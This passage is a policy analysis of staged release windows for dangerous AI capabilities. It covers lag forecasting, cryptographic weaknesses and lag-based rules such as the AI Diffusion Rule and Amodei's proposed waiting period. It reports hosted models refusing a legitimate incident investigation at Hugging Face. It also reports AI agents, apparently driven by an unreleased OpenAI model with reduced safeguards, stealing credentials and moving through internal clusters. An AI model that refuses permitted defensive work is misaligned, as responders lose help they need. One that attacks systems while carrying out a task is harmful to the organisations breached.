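As before, *μ* is the defenders' rate of deployment and *λ* is the adversaries' rate of obtaining a substitute. The window *τ* uses the same time unit as the rates, and the constant e is about 2.718. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by the release date, so it rises from zero towards one as the window gets longer.

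Commey assumes that both rates are constant. If an adversary has an 11% chance of getting a substitute in the first month, it still has an 11% chance in the tenth month, provided it hasn't succeeded by then. Most people find it easier to estimate a median, the time by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened, than a rate. A constant rate equals 0.693 divided by the median.

If the release window is six months, the median time to a substitute is six months and the median time to deployment is nine months, then *λ* is 0.693/6 = 0.116 per month and *μ* is 0.693/9 = 0.077 per month. The fraction is 0.40 and the bracket is 0.685, so the chance that deployment comes first within the window is their product, 27%. The adversary obtains a substitute first in about 41% of cases, and in just under a third neither has happened when the laboratory releases the model.

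| Window | Median time to a substitute | Median time to deployment | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 27% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 21% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 32% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | 36% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 4.5 months | 46% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 58% |

Deployment speed matters most in these examples. Starting from 27%, doubling the time to a substitute adds five percentage points, doubling the window adds nine, and halving the deployment time adds 19. In this model, halving the deployment time has the same effect as doubling both the time to a substitute and the window, so it always helps more than doubling the time to a substitute alone.

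A laboratory that is unsure of its lag forecast should therefore put much of its effort into estimating deployment time. If the median time to a substitute could be anything from three to 12 months, the chance of success is between 21% and 32%. If the median time to deployment could be anything from 4.5 to 18 months, the chance is between 15% and 46%. Deployment is also easier to study, because the laboratory can ask its partners how long their last ten fixes took, while rivals keep their training runs secret.

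A long window can be almost useless. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and restricting the model permanently would barely raise that rate.

The formula wrongly assumes constant rates. A rival that has to train a new model can't finish in the first week, so the early months are safer than the formula predicts. If the substitute in the first example arrived after exactly six months, defenders would have a 37% chance instead of 27%. Deployment can also slow during the window. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a stock of undiscovered flaws that new code keeps refilling while AI multiplies the rate of discovery. If maintainers can't repair flaws any faster, reports pile up and the later ones wait longest, which plausibly explains why open-source maintainers had fixed only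 about 4% of Anthropic's reports by November. Commey also leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders.

The formula also cannot give the best length for a window, because it ignores the downsides of waiting. Commey's fuller model includes them, along with the benefits of release and the harm from casual misuse. Across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, a defender-first window was the best policy in 31%, immediate open release with safeguards in 44% and permanent control in 18%. Commey does not treat these shares as probabilities, and they changed considerably with the range allowed for each input. The simple formula is still useful for rejecting a window that has little chance of working.

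### Defenders left outside

A window also delays everyone the laboratory did not select. If an actor finds a substitute at rate *λ*, the probability that it still has none after time *t* is e^(−*λt*). Commey multiplies this probability by the model's usefulness to that actor to estimate how much a release would add.

Suppose the median time to get a substitute for a restricted model is three months for a state agency and 24 months for a hospital. After a year of restriction, the agency has a 6% chance of still being without one, and the hospital has a 71% chance. A petty criminal with no other route is almost certain to be without one. Releasing the model then would help the agency little but the hospital and the criminal a lot. The laboratory has to judge whether the hospital's better protection outweighs the criminal's new opportunities.

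A related problem is that model refusals can slow defenders, as they did when Hugging Face responded to an intrusion in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, and that AI agents then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The response team tried to use hosted AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

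Hugging Face did not name those models at first, but Fortune (2026) reports that it later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". By running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the team did in hours work that would usually take days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company's systems. Commey recounts that OpenAI later said the main driver of the attack was one of its own unreleased research models, running with reduced safeguards. The attackers therefore had a model that no outsider could use, while the defenders had to find one that would accept their data.

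Hugging Face wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advised defenders to test a capable model on their own infrastructure before an incident. This advice suits a company with servers and AI engineers, but a small hospital has neither. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, pointed out that no leading provider offered a verified way for legitimate responders to get past the safeguards.

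Commey suggests an emergency mode, in which a provider approves identified responders for a particular case, gives them an isolated workspace, keeps tamper-evident logs and reviews the use afterwards. A laboratory should set up this mode before a release window begins, since a responder can't wait days for approval during an attack. It should also record how often it refuses defensive work and how long an override takes. Nobody has published such figures.

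### Earlier warning and disclosure deadlines

Toner's adaptation buffer starts earlier than a release window. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which may be before any laboratory has a finished model. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI's tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

In the first worked example, giving defenders three months' warning before the window begins raises their chance of finishing first from 27% to 42%, if no adversary gets a substitute in the meantime. Extending the window by six months instead would raise it to only 36%. Warning is also easy to give, because defenders don't need the model to replace old equipment or hire staff.

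Toner distinguishes a frontier target, such as tracking who has the most capable system, from a fixed-capability target, such as stopping a novice from attacking a power grid. Controls on large computing clusters can help with a frontier target for years. A fixed capability gets cheaper to develop every year, so keeping it from spreading would require watching more and more people. Even a well-used buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if somebody finds a technique that makes already available models much better at hacking.

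Research on software disclosure is useful for deciding how to end a window. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a vendor should have to fix a flaw before the public learns of it. The length of this period affects how quickly the vendor produces a patch and how good it is. A coordinating body can therefore use the deadline to influence the vendor, and *μ* partly depends on *τ*.

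Evidence from real vendors supports this. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) found that disclosing a flaw raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. The study measured the effect of disclosure itself, which also informs attackers, so a deadline set in advance may have a smaller effect.

*SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days, just under the limit, which suggests that vendors pace their work to it. Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. These figures give a laboratory a starting estimate for deployment, but they exclude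 the time users take to install a fix after the vendor publishes it.

The same review found that the time from disclosure to attack had not become noticeably shorter. Landolt and colleagues make the more alarming claim that attackers now need only hours to turn a patch into a working attack. Both can be true, because building an attack quickly doesn't mean anyone uses it, and the US catalogue of exploited flaws includes only those with reliable evidence of an attack.

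Landolt and colleagues argue that secrecy before disclosure is getting harder to rely on. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat, who was already seeing separate groups use language models to find the same flaw while it was still secret. These duplicate discoveries weaken the case for the 90-day custom, but they help forecasters because they are direct evidence of how fast others rediscover flaws.

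### A six-step procedure

Alder, the invented company whose model finds flaws in home routers, could set its window as follows.

1. **Name the actors and the use.** Alder lists rival laboratories, state agencies, criminals, router makers and small internet providers, and defines a substitute as a model that finds half the flaws in a private test set. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) shows what such a test can look like. It gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a precise result, and pointing a model to the right file makes the task easier, but Alder could run a larger version on each new rival model.

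2. **Start from past lags.** Alder uses cases with the same kind of capability and actor, such as the four to seven months that AISI measured for open-weight models on cyber tasks. It then adjusts the estimate and writes down why. A published method is a reason to shorten it, and a sudden jump that needed a much larger training run is a reason to lengthen it.

3. **Give a range with probabilities.** Alder replaces "about a year" with a separate forecast for each kind of access.

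| Event | Chance within 6 months | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Another laboratory has an equal model | 50% | 75% |
| Customers can buy access to one | 30% | 60% |
| An individual can run one on a graphics card | 10% | 40% |

4. **Tie release to deployed protection.** Commey recommends milestones such as tested patches, protected systems, covered open-source software and support for organisations that could not otherwise install a fix. Alder might require that 80% of the affected routers in use have the update. A milestone alone could keep the model restricted for ever, which may suit a company that profits from exclusivity. Alder therefore also sets a date by which it must either release the model or publish its reasons for waiting and a new forecast.

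5. **List the events that reopen the decision.** Commey's list includes new foreign open-weight models, a large fall in running costs, evidence that users have removed safeguards, and defenders' failure to deploy promised protection. Alder adds theft of its files and repeated rediscovery of the flaws it has reported. None of these should trigger release automatically, since restriction may still keep the capability from less skilled attackers.

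6. **Publish the forecast and score it.** One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the invented case, the three events came after four, nine and 21 months. Alder's six probabilities would score 0.12, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Outsiders would have to wait for the full score, because the rival that finished first kept its model secret until the following year.

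Alder also needs to measure whether the window protected anyone. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, suggests one way. It compares firms that had early access with firms that didn't, counting the days between a vendor reserving a public identifier for a flaw and publishing the flaw. The vendor knew about the flaw for at least that long before the public did. The comparison group is important because all software makers may be getting faster, whether or not they had the model.

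Publishing some forecasts would help attackers. A laboratory can instead publish a cryptographic hash of such a forecast and reveal the text later, as Anthropic did with its reports of unfixed flaws.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are a hard test for this procedure. They lie in the mathematics of some current encryption methods, so no vendor can fix them with an ordinary patch. The main defence is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers. The newer US standards rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect those standards.

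State agencies are the adversaries most likely to have another route, since they employ cryptographers and have experience stealing secrets. The defenders include almost everyone who uses the internet. Most of them will depend on large suppliers. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists eight that backed a faster move: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their updates will reach many customers automatically, but some older equipment will need new hardware.

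The best public evidence about the lag is that two laboratories separately found weaknesses "in recent months", which suggests that a third well-equipped laboratory could do so fairly soon. This evidence is limited because the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and both may have relied on similar unreleased models. AISI's lag of four to seven months comes from tests of hacking software, which are a poor guide to discoveries in mathematics. The announcement may also shorten the lag, as the news about GPT-3 did, because rivals learn from it that there is something to find. A sensible forecast would therefore range from months to years.

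Deployment times are better known. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a US executive order from June requires government agencies to move their most important systems to the new key-exchange methods by 2030 and the new digital-signature methods by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish.

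If a migration finishes exactly on its deadline, it is in time only if nobody has a substitute by then. The table below gives the chance that nobody does for three possible median times until a substitute appears, assuming a constant rate and counting each deadline to the end of the stated period. The medians are illustrative, not estimates.

| Migration | Substitute after 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
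|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, by June 2027 | 45% | 82% | 92% |
| Government's most important systems, key exchange, by 2030 | Under 1% | 24% | 57% |
| All agencies, by 2035 | Under 1% | 4% | 28% |

Under each of these assumptions, the two companies would have a fair chance but the government's schedule would not be comfortable, so the case for moving faster does not depend on a precise forecast. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies reached a similar conclusion in a joint statement on 2 December. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but expected criminals and foreign adversaries to use such AI capabilities eventually and called for quick upgrades.

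Even these figures are too optimistic for data that must stay secret for years. Matishak and Martin report the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A migration in 2027 won't protect a message if someone records it today and can break its encryption in 2029. Replacing the old method in time does prevent most of the harm from forged digital signatures, which prove who wrote a document or program, because a forgery is useful only while systems still accept that method.

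The companies must also decide what to reveal and when. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticised the US government for not saying which encryption methods are affected, and argued that panic is an expensive way to make major upgrades. Without that information, a hospital with 50 old systems can't know which to replace first. Naming the methods would help the hospital, but would also show attackers where to look. In Commey's model without a release date, naming them is worthwhile if it speeds up defenders by a larger factor than attackers. The companies could tell large suppliers the names in confidence first and the public at a later date, while keeping the methods of attack secret for longer.

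NSA guidance is a partial substitute for naming the vulnerable encryption methods. The agency tells operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, without saying that any is broken. As a stopgap, it allows larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA. Some defenders can therefore start making changes before they know the details of a vulnerability.

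The replacement standards could also prove weaker than expected. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards. Anthropic reported no practical threat but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". A laboratory should reconsider its decision if a stronger result of that kind appears, or if there is evidence that another group has found the withheld weaknesses or is using them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to swap one encryption method for another as the real measure of readiness. An organisation that can do this quickly will be safer even if the forecast is wrong or the new standard proves weak.

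So far Anthropic and OpenAI have given a date for protecting their own systems, and outsiders can check in July 2027 whether they met it. They have not published a forecast of when others will find the weaknesses, a date for naming the affected methods, or a list of events that would change their plans. They have good reason to keep the attacks secret, but they could publish a hash of their lag forecast and a date for reviewing the secrecy without revealing anything about how the attacks work.

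## Laws and company policies that depend on how far rivals are behind

A laboratory can revise its release window as soon as the forecast it was based on proves wrong. Laws and published policies are slower to change, and several depend on how far rivals are behind. Some compare closed models with the best open-weight model, some take effect when a rival releases something similar, and one proposal sets a fixed number of days. They differ in who measures the lag and in what happens if the measurement is wrong.

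### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and AI models through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times as many as GPT-3. Applications for most destinations would face a presumption of denial. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies could store such weights in most countries without a licence if they met security conditions, and foreign customers could still use the models online. The rule was a government-run staged release, since the bureau wanted time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the weights spread.

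The rule did not cover open-weight models. As far as the bureau knew, nobody had trained one above the limit, and it judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. It concluded that the benefits of publishing weights were greater than the risks for now. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would steal a model when a better one was openly available.

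The rule therefore controlled only closed models that were ahead of the best open-weight ones. It assumed that closed models had a lead but made no assumption about how long the lead would last. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that the threshold could "float upwards" as developers published better open-weight models. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic. This claim is too strong if closed models are well ahead, because the rule still covered the most capable ones. But if an open-weight equivalent usually appears within four months, the control delays access by four months at most.

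Exporters could measure the gap themselves, follow the bureau's guidance or rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. ArentFox Schiff expected some companies to find self-classification difficult. The rule also contained two versions of the test. Its explanation exempted closed models that were "less powerful" than the best open one, while its technical note exempted those trained with fewer operations than it takes to train a model that matches the best open one on a combination of common benchmarks.

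These versions can give opposite answers. DeepSeek released R1 five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Its base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula *C* = 6*ND*, or a thirtieth of the limit. R1 would have exempted every less capable closed model under the explanation, but it might have exempted none above the limit under the technical note, because R1 showed that such a capable model needs relatively few operations.

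Averaging benchmarks can also hide gaps in specific abilities. Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier in general ability than in building exploits. Under a rule based on general scores, publishing its weights could have lifted restrictions on closed models that were far better at attacking software.

None of this happened, because the rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the bureau told its staff not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. The bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with countries placed in a lower tier. Neither reason concerned the gap between open and closed models. The AGORA database of AI policy lists the rule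 as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

*The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a newsletter article, argues that no statute now backs the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview, and that they last only while the model keeps a meaningful lead over open-weight models and the White House keeps applying informal pressure. The government used a formal order in June 2026 but lifted it after 18 days.

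### The recommendation to monitor open models

The exemption for open weights was in line with advice from another part of the Commerce Department. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government not restrict open-weight models yet. It advised officials to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. In the Diffusion Rule, the department cited this report and promised that the government would "continue to actively monitor" open-weight models.

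Some monitoring followed, despite the change of president. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, and a month later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models and asked CAISI to assess Chinese systems. CAISI has since tested several, including GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart AISI, Kimi K3. Each assessment covered one model at one time, but a rule that depends on the lag needs the same tests repeated at regular intervals, with a margin of error.

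### When a rival releases first

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm, lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The reason is that OpenAI's restraint prevents less harm once people can get the capability elsewhere. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

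This clause needs no forecast, since it applies only after a rival has released a system. But OpenAI decides whether that system is comparable to its own, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It is most likely to make a mistake by counting a model that is similar overall but weaker at the dangerous task, or one that few people can run. The promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's also gives limited protection if several companies have similar clauses, because each then only has to be safer than the most careless developer.

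Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a similar clause that could apply earlier. It let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Judging that a rival was about to pass the threshold required a lag forecast. If the rival took longer than predicted, Anthropic would have weakened its safeguards while its model was still the only one of its kind.

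Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, used the lag differently. According to TIME, Anthropic promised to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A company that underestimates its lead could therefore conclude that it has no duty to wait. In May, Amodei guessed that other laboratories were one to three months behind. It is debatable whether that counts as a lead, and Anthropic also makes that judgement itself.

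The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, is stricter about comparisons. The July 2025 text lets a company do less testing, such as skipping outside evaluation of a particular risk, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model's risks must be acceptable, and the company must know enough about how that model works. A company therefore cannot use a rival's reckless release to justify lower standards. The Code does not rely on a predicted lag, so its main weakness is that a quick comparison of benchmark scores may miss a dangerous difference between the models.

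The AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies. This definition compares a model with the most advanced models of any kind, whereas the Diffusion Rule considered whether it exceeded the best open model. As the frontier advances, a model can fall behind it without becoming any less dangerous.

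### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's proposal limits how a developer uses a new model internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He believed "even an extra year or two" for safety work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

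On 30 November he suggested a law to slow this process. A company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. This rule would not stop the company from selling the model during the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models.

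The proposal still assumes that the waiting country is far enough ahead to wait, even though the number of days does not come from a lag forecast. 观察者网's *AI"踩不踩刹车",怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reports that Amodei said in September that democracies should slow down only as much as they can while staying ahead of China. He warned that China could gain an advantage if the United States held back and China did not, so any agreement would need strict verification. He also wanted tighter controls on chips, distillation and model weights to keep the gap from closing.

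In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer to the objection about China, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

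In May, Amodei had put Chinese models six to 12 months behind, which is longer than one wait of 60 to 90 days. But the wait would apply again to each much stronger model, so the total delay is what matters. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the total delay with the group's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

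| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Both sets of estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

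If these estimates are about right, the wait is much shorter than Amodei's "extra year or two", as Gould and Bostock point out. Amodei also wants an agency to block models that reach dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, considers the power to stop a training run the most far-reaching idea in Amodei's essay. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI's capabilities but, Parekh notes, did not specify a waiting period or who would enforce the limits.

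A delay of 126 days could still be a large part of the American lead. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models on cyber tasks, and 126 days is just over four months. If the delay didn't slow Chinese developers, it could use up the whole lead at the lower end of that range. It probably would slow them somewhat, because they learn from American models and would have less to copy. AISI's figure comes from hacking tests, so it may not apply to AI research.

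Critics disagree about whether the wait is too short or too long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate 14 days is. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts improving itself, so the waits would total 84 days at most. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

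*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the opposite complaint about the September plan. President Trump also opposed slowing down, saying that whoever wins AI wins. If Lifland is right that safety work needs longer than the lead allows, both sides have a point, because a wait long enough to make AI safe would give up the lead. Only an agreement with China could then avoid a choice between safety and the lead.

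Others question Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself when Anthropic is winning the race. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that companies worried about their own models could slow down. Anthropic has done so slightly, with the 14-day wait and a six-week delay to its next large training run. Lifland estimates that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

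In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States must lead on, by how much and for how long. This objection matters most for writing a law, because without answers no agency could tell whether a 90-day wait had reduced the US lead too much. The passage that sets out the wait lets the agency lengthen it but does not mention shortening it if competitors get closer.

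### What a regulator can do

The obvious objection to any lag-based rule is that foreign developers can publish open-weight models whenever they like. American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from doing so. The EU has somewhat more power over foreign developers, because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe and does not exempt the most powerful open models from its safety duties. But no regulator can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A regulator can still improve its own decisions in four ways.

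An agency could measure the lag by running the same private tests on the best open and closed models every three months, with a separate result and error range for each dangerous skill. Commey recommends also counting the people who could use the capability for the first time after a public release. The agency could include foreign releases, since testers can download them. Models that foreign developers keep private are harder to measure, so the agency should report the results as a lag behind known models. It could ask domestic developers for access to unreleased models and measure the lag from the end of training, which would remove the distortion that staged release causes.

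The Diffusion Rule called for an annual review of how many chips each country could buy, but an annual review is too slow for a control on models. If an open-weight equivalent arrives after four to seven months, a restriction reviewed after 12 months could outlast its original justification by five to eight months. A first review after four months would not prevent a foreign release, but it would limit how long defenders wait because of an outdated forecast.

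**Define triggers.** A regulator can decide in advance which events will shorten or extend a window.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A downloadable model passes the test for the restricted use | Review within two weeks; shorten the window unless it still keeps out people who cannot run that model |
| Defenders finish early | Release sooner |
| Defenders are late and nobody has a substitute | Extend once, for a fixed period |
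| The measured lag becomes shorter than the time left in the window | Bring the review forward |

Foreign releases are the biggest difficulty here, because a foreign company could end an American restriction by releasing a model, perhaps on purpose. That is a good reason for a release to start a review instead of ending the restriction automatically, as the Diffusion Rule's exemption would have done. Reviewers could also decide to give more defenders access immediately, which is useful even when the foreign model can't be withdrawn.

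Triggers also need protection against false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly reports a match for 5% of new models, and the agency tests ten models a year. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the agency requires two tests with independent errors to agree, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

A regulator could require developers to file a confidential forecast, as specific as Alder's, before restricting a model. Foreign developers would not have to take part, because the aim is to find out how well the domestic company predicts their progress. The regulator should penalise companies for not filing a forecast but not for honest errors, because companies that feared a penalty for being wrong would give ranges too wide to be useful. It should also commission an outside forecast for comparison. Each company restricts only a few models, so it could take years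 to learn whose forecasts are reliable. Pooling several companies' records would speed this up.
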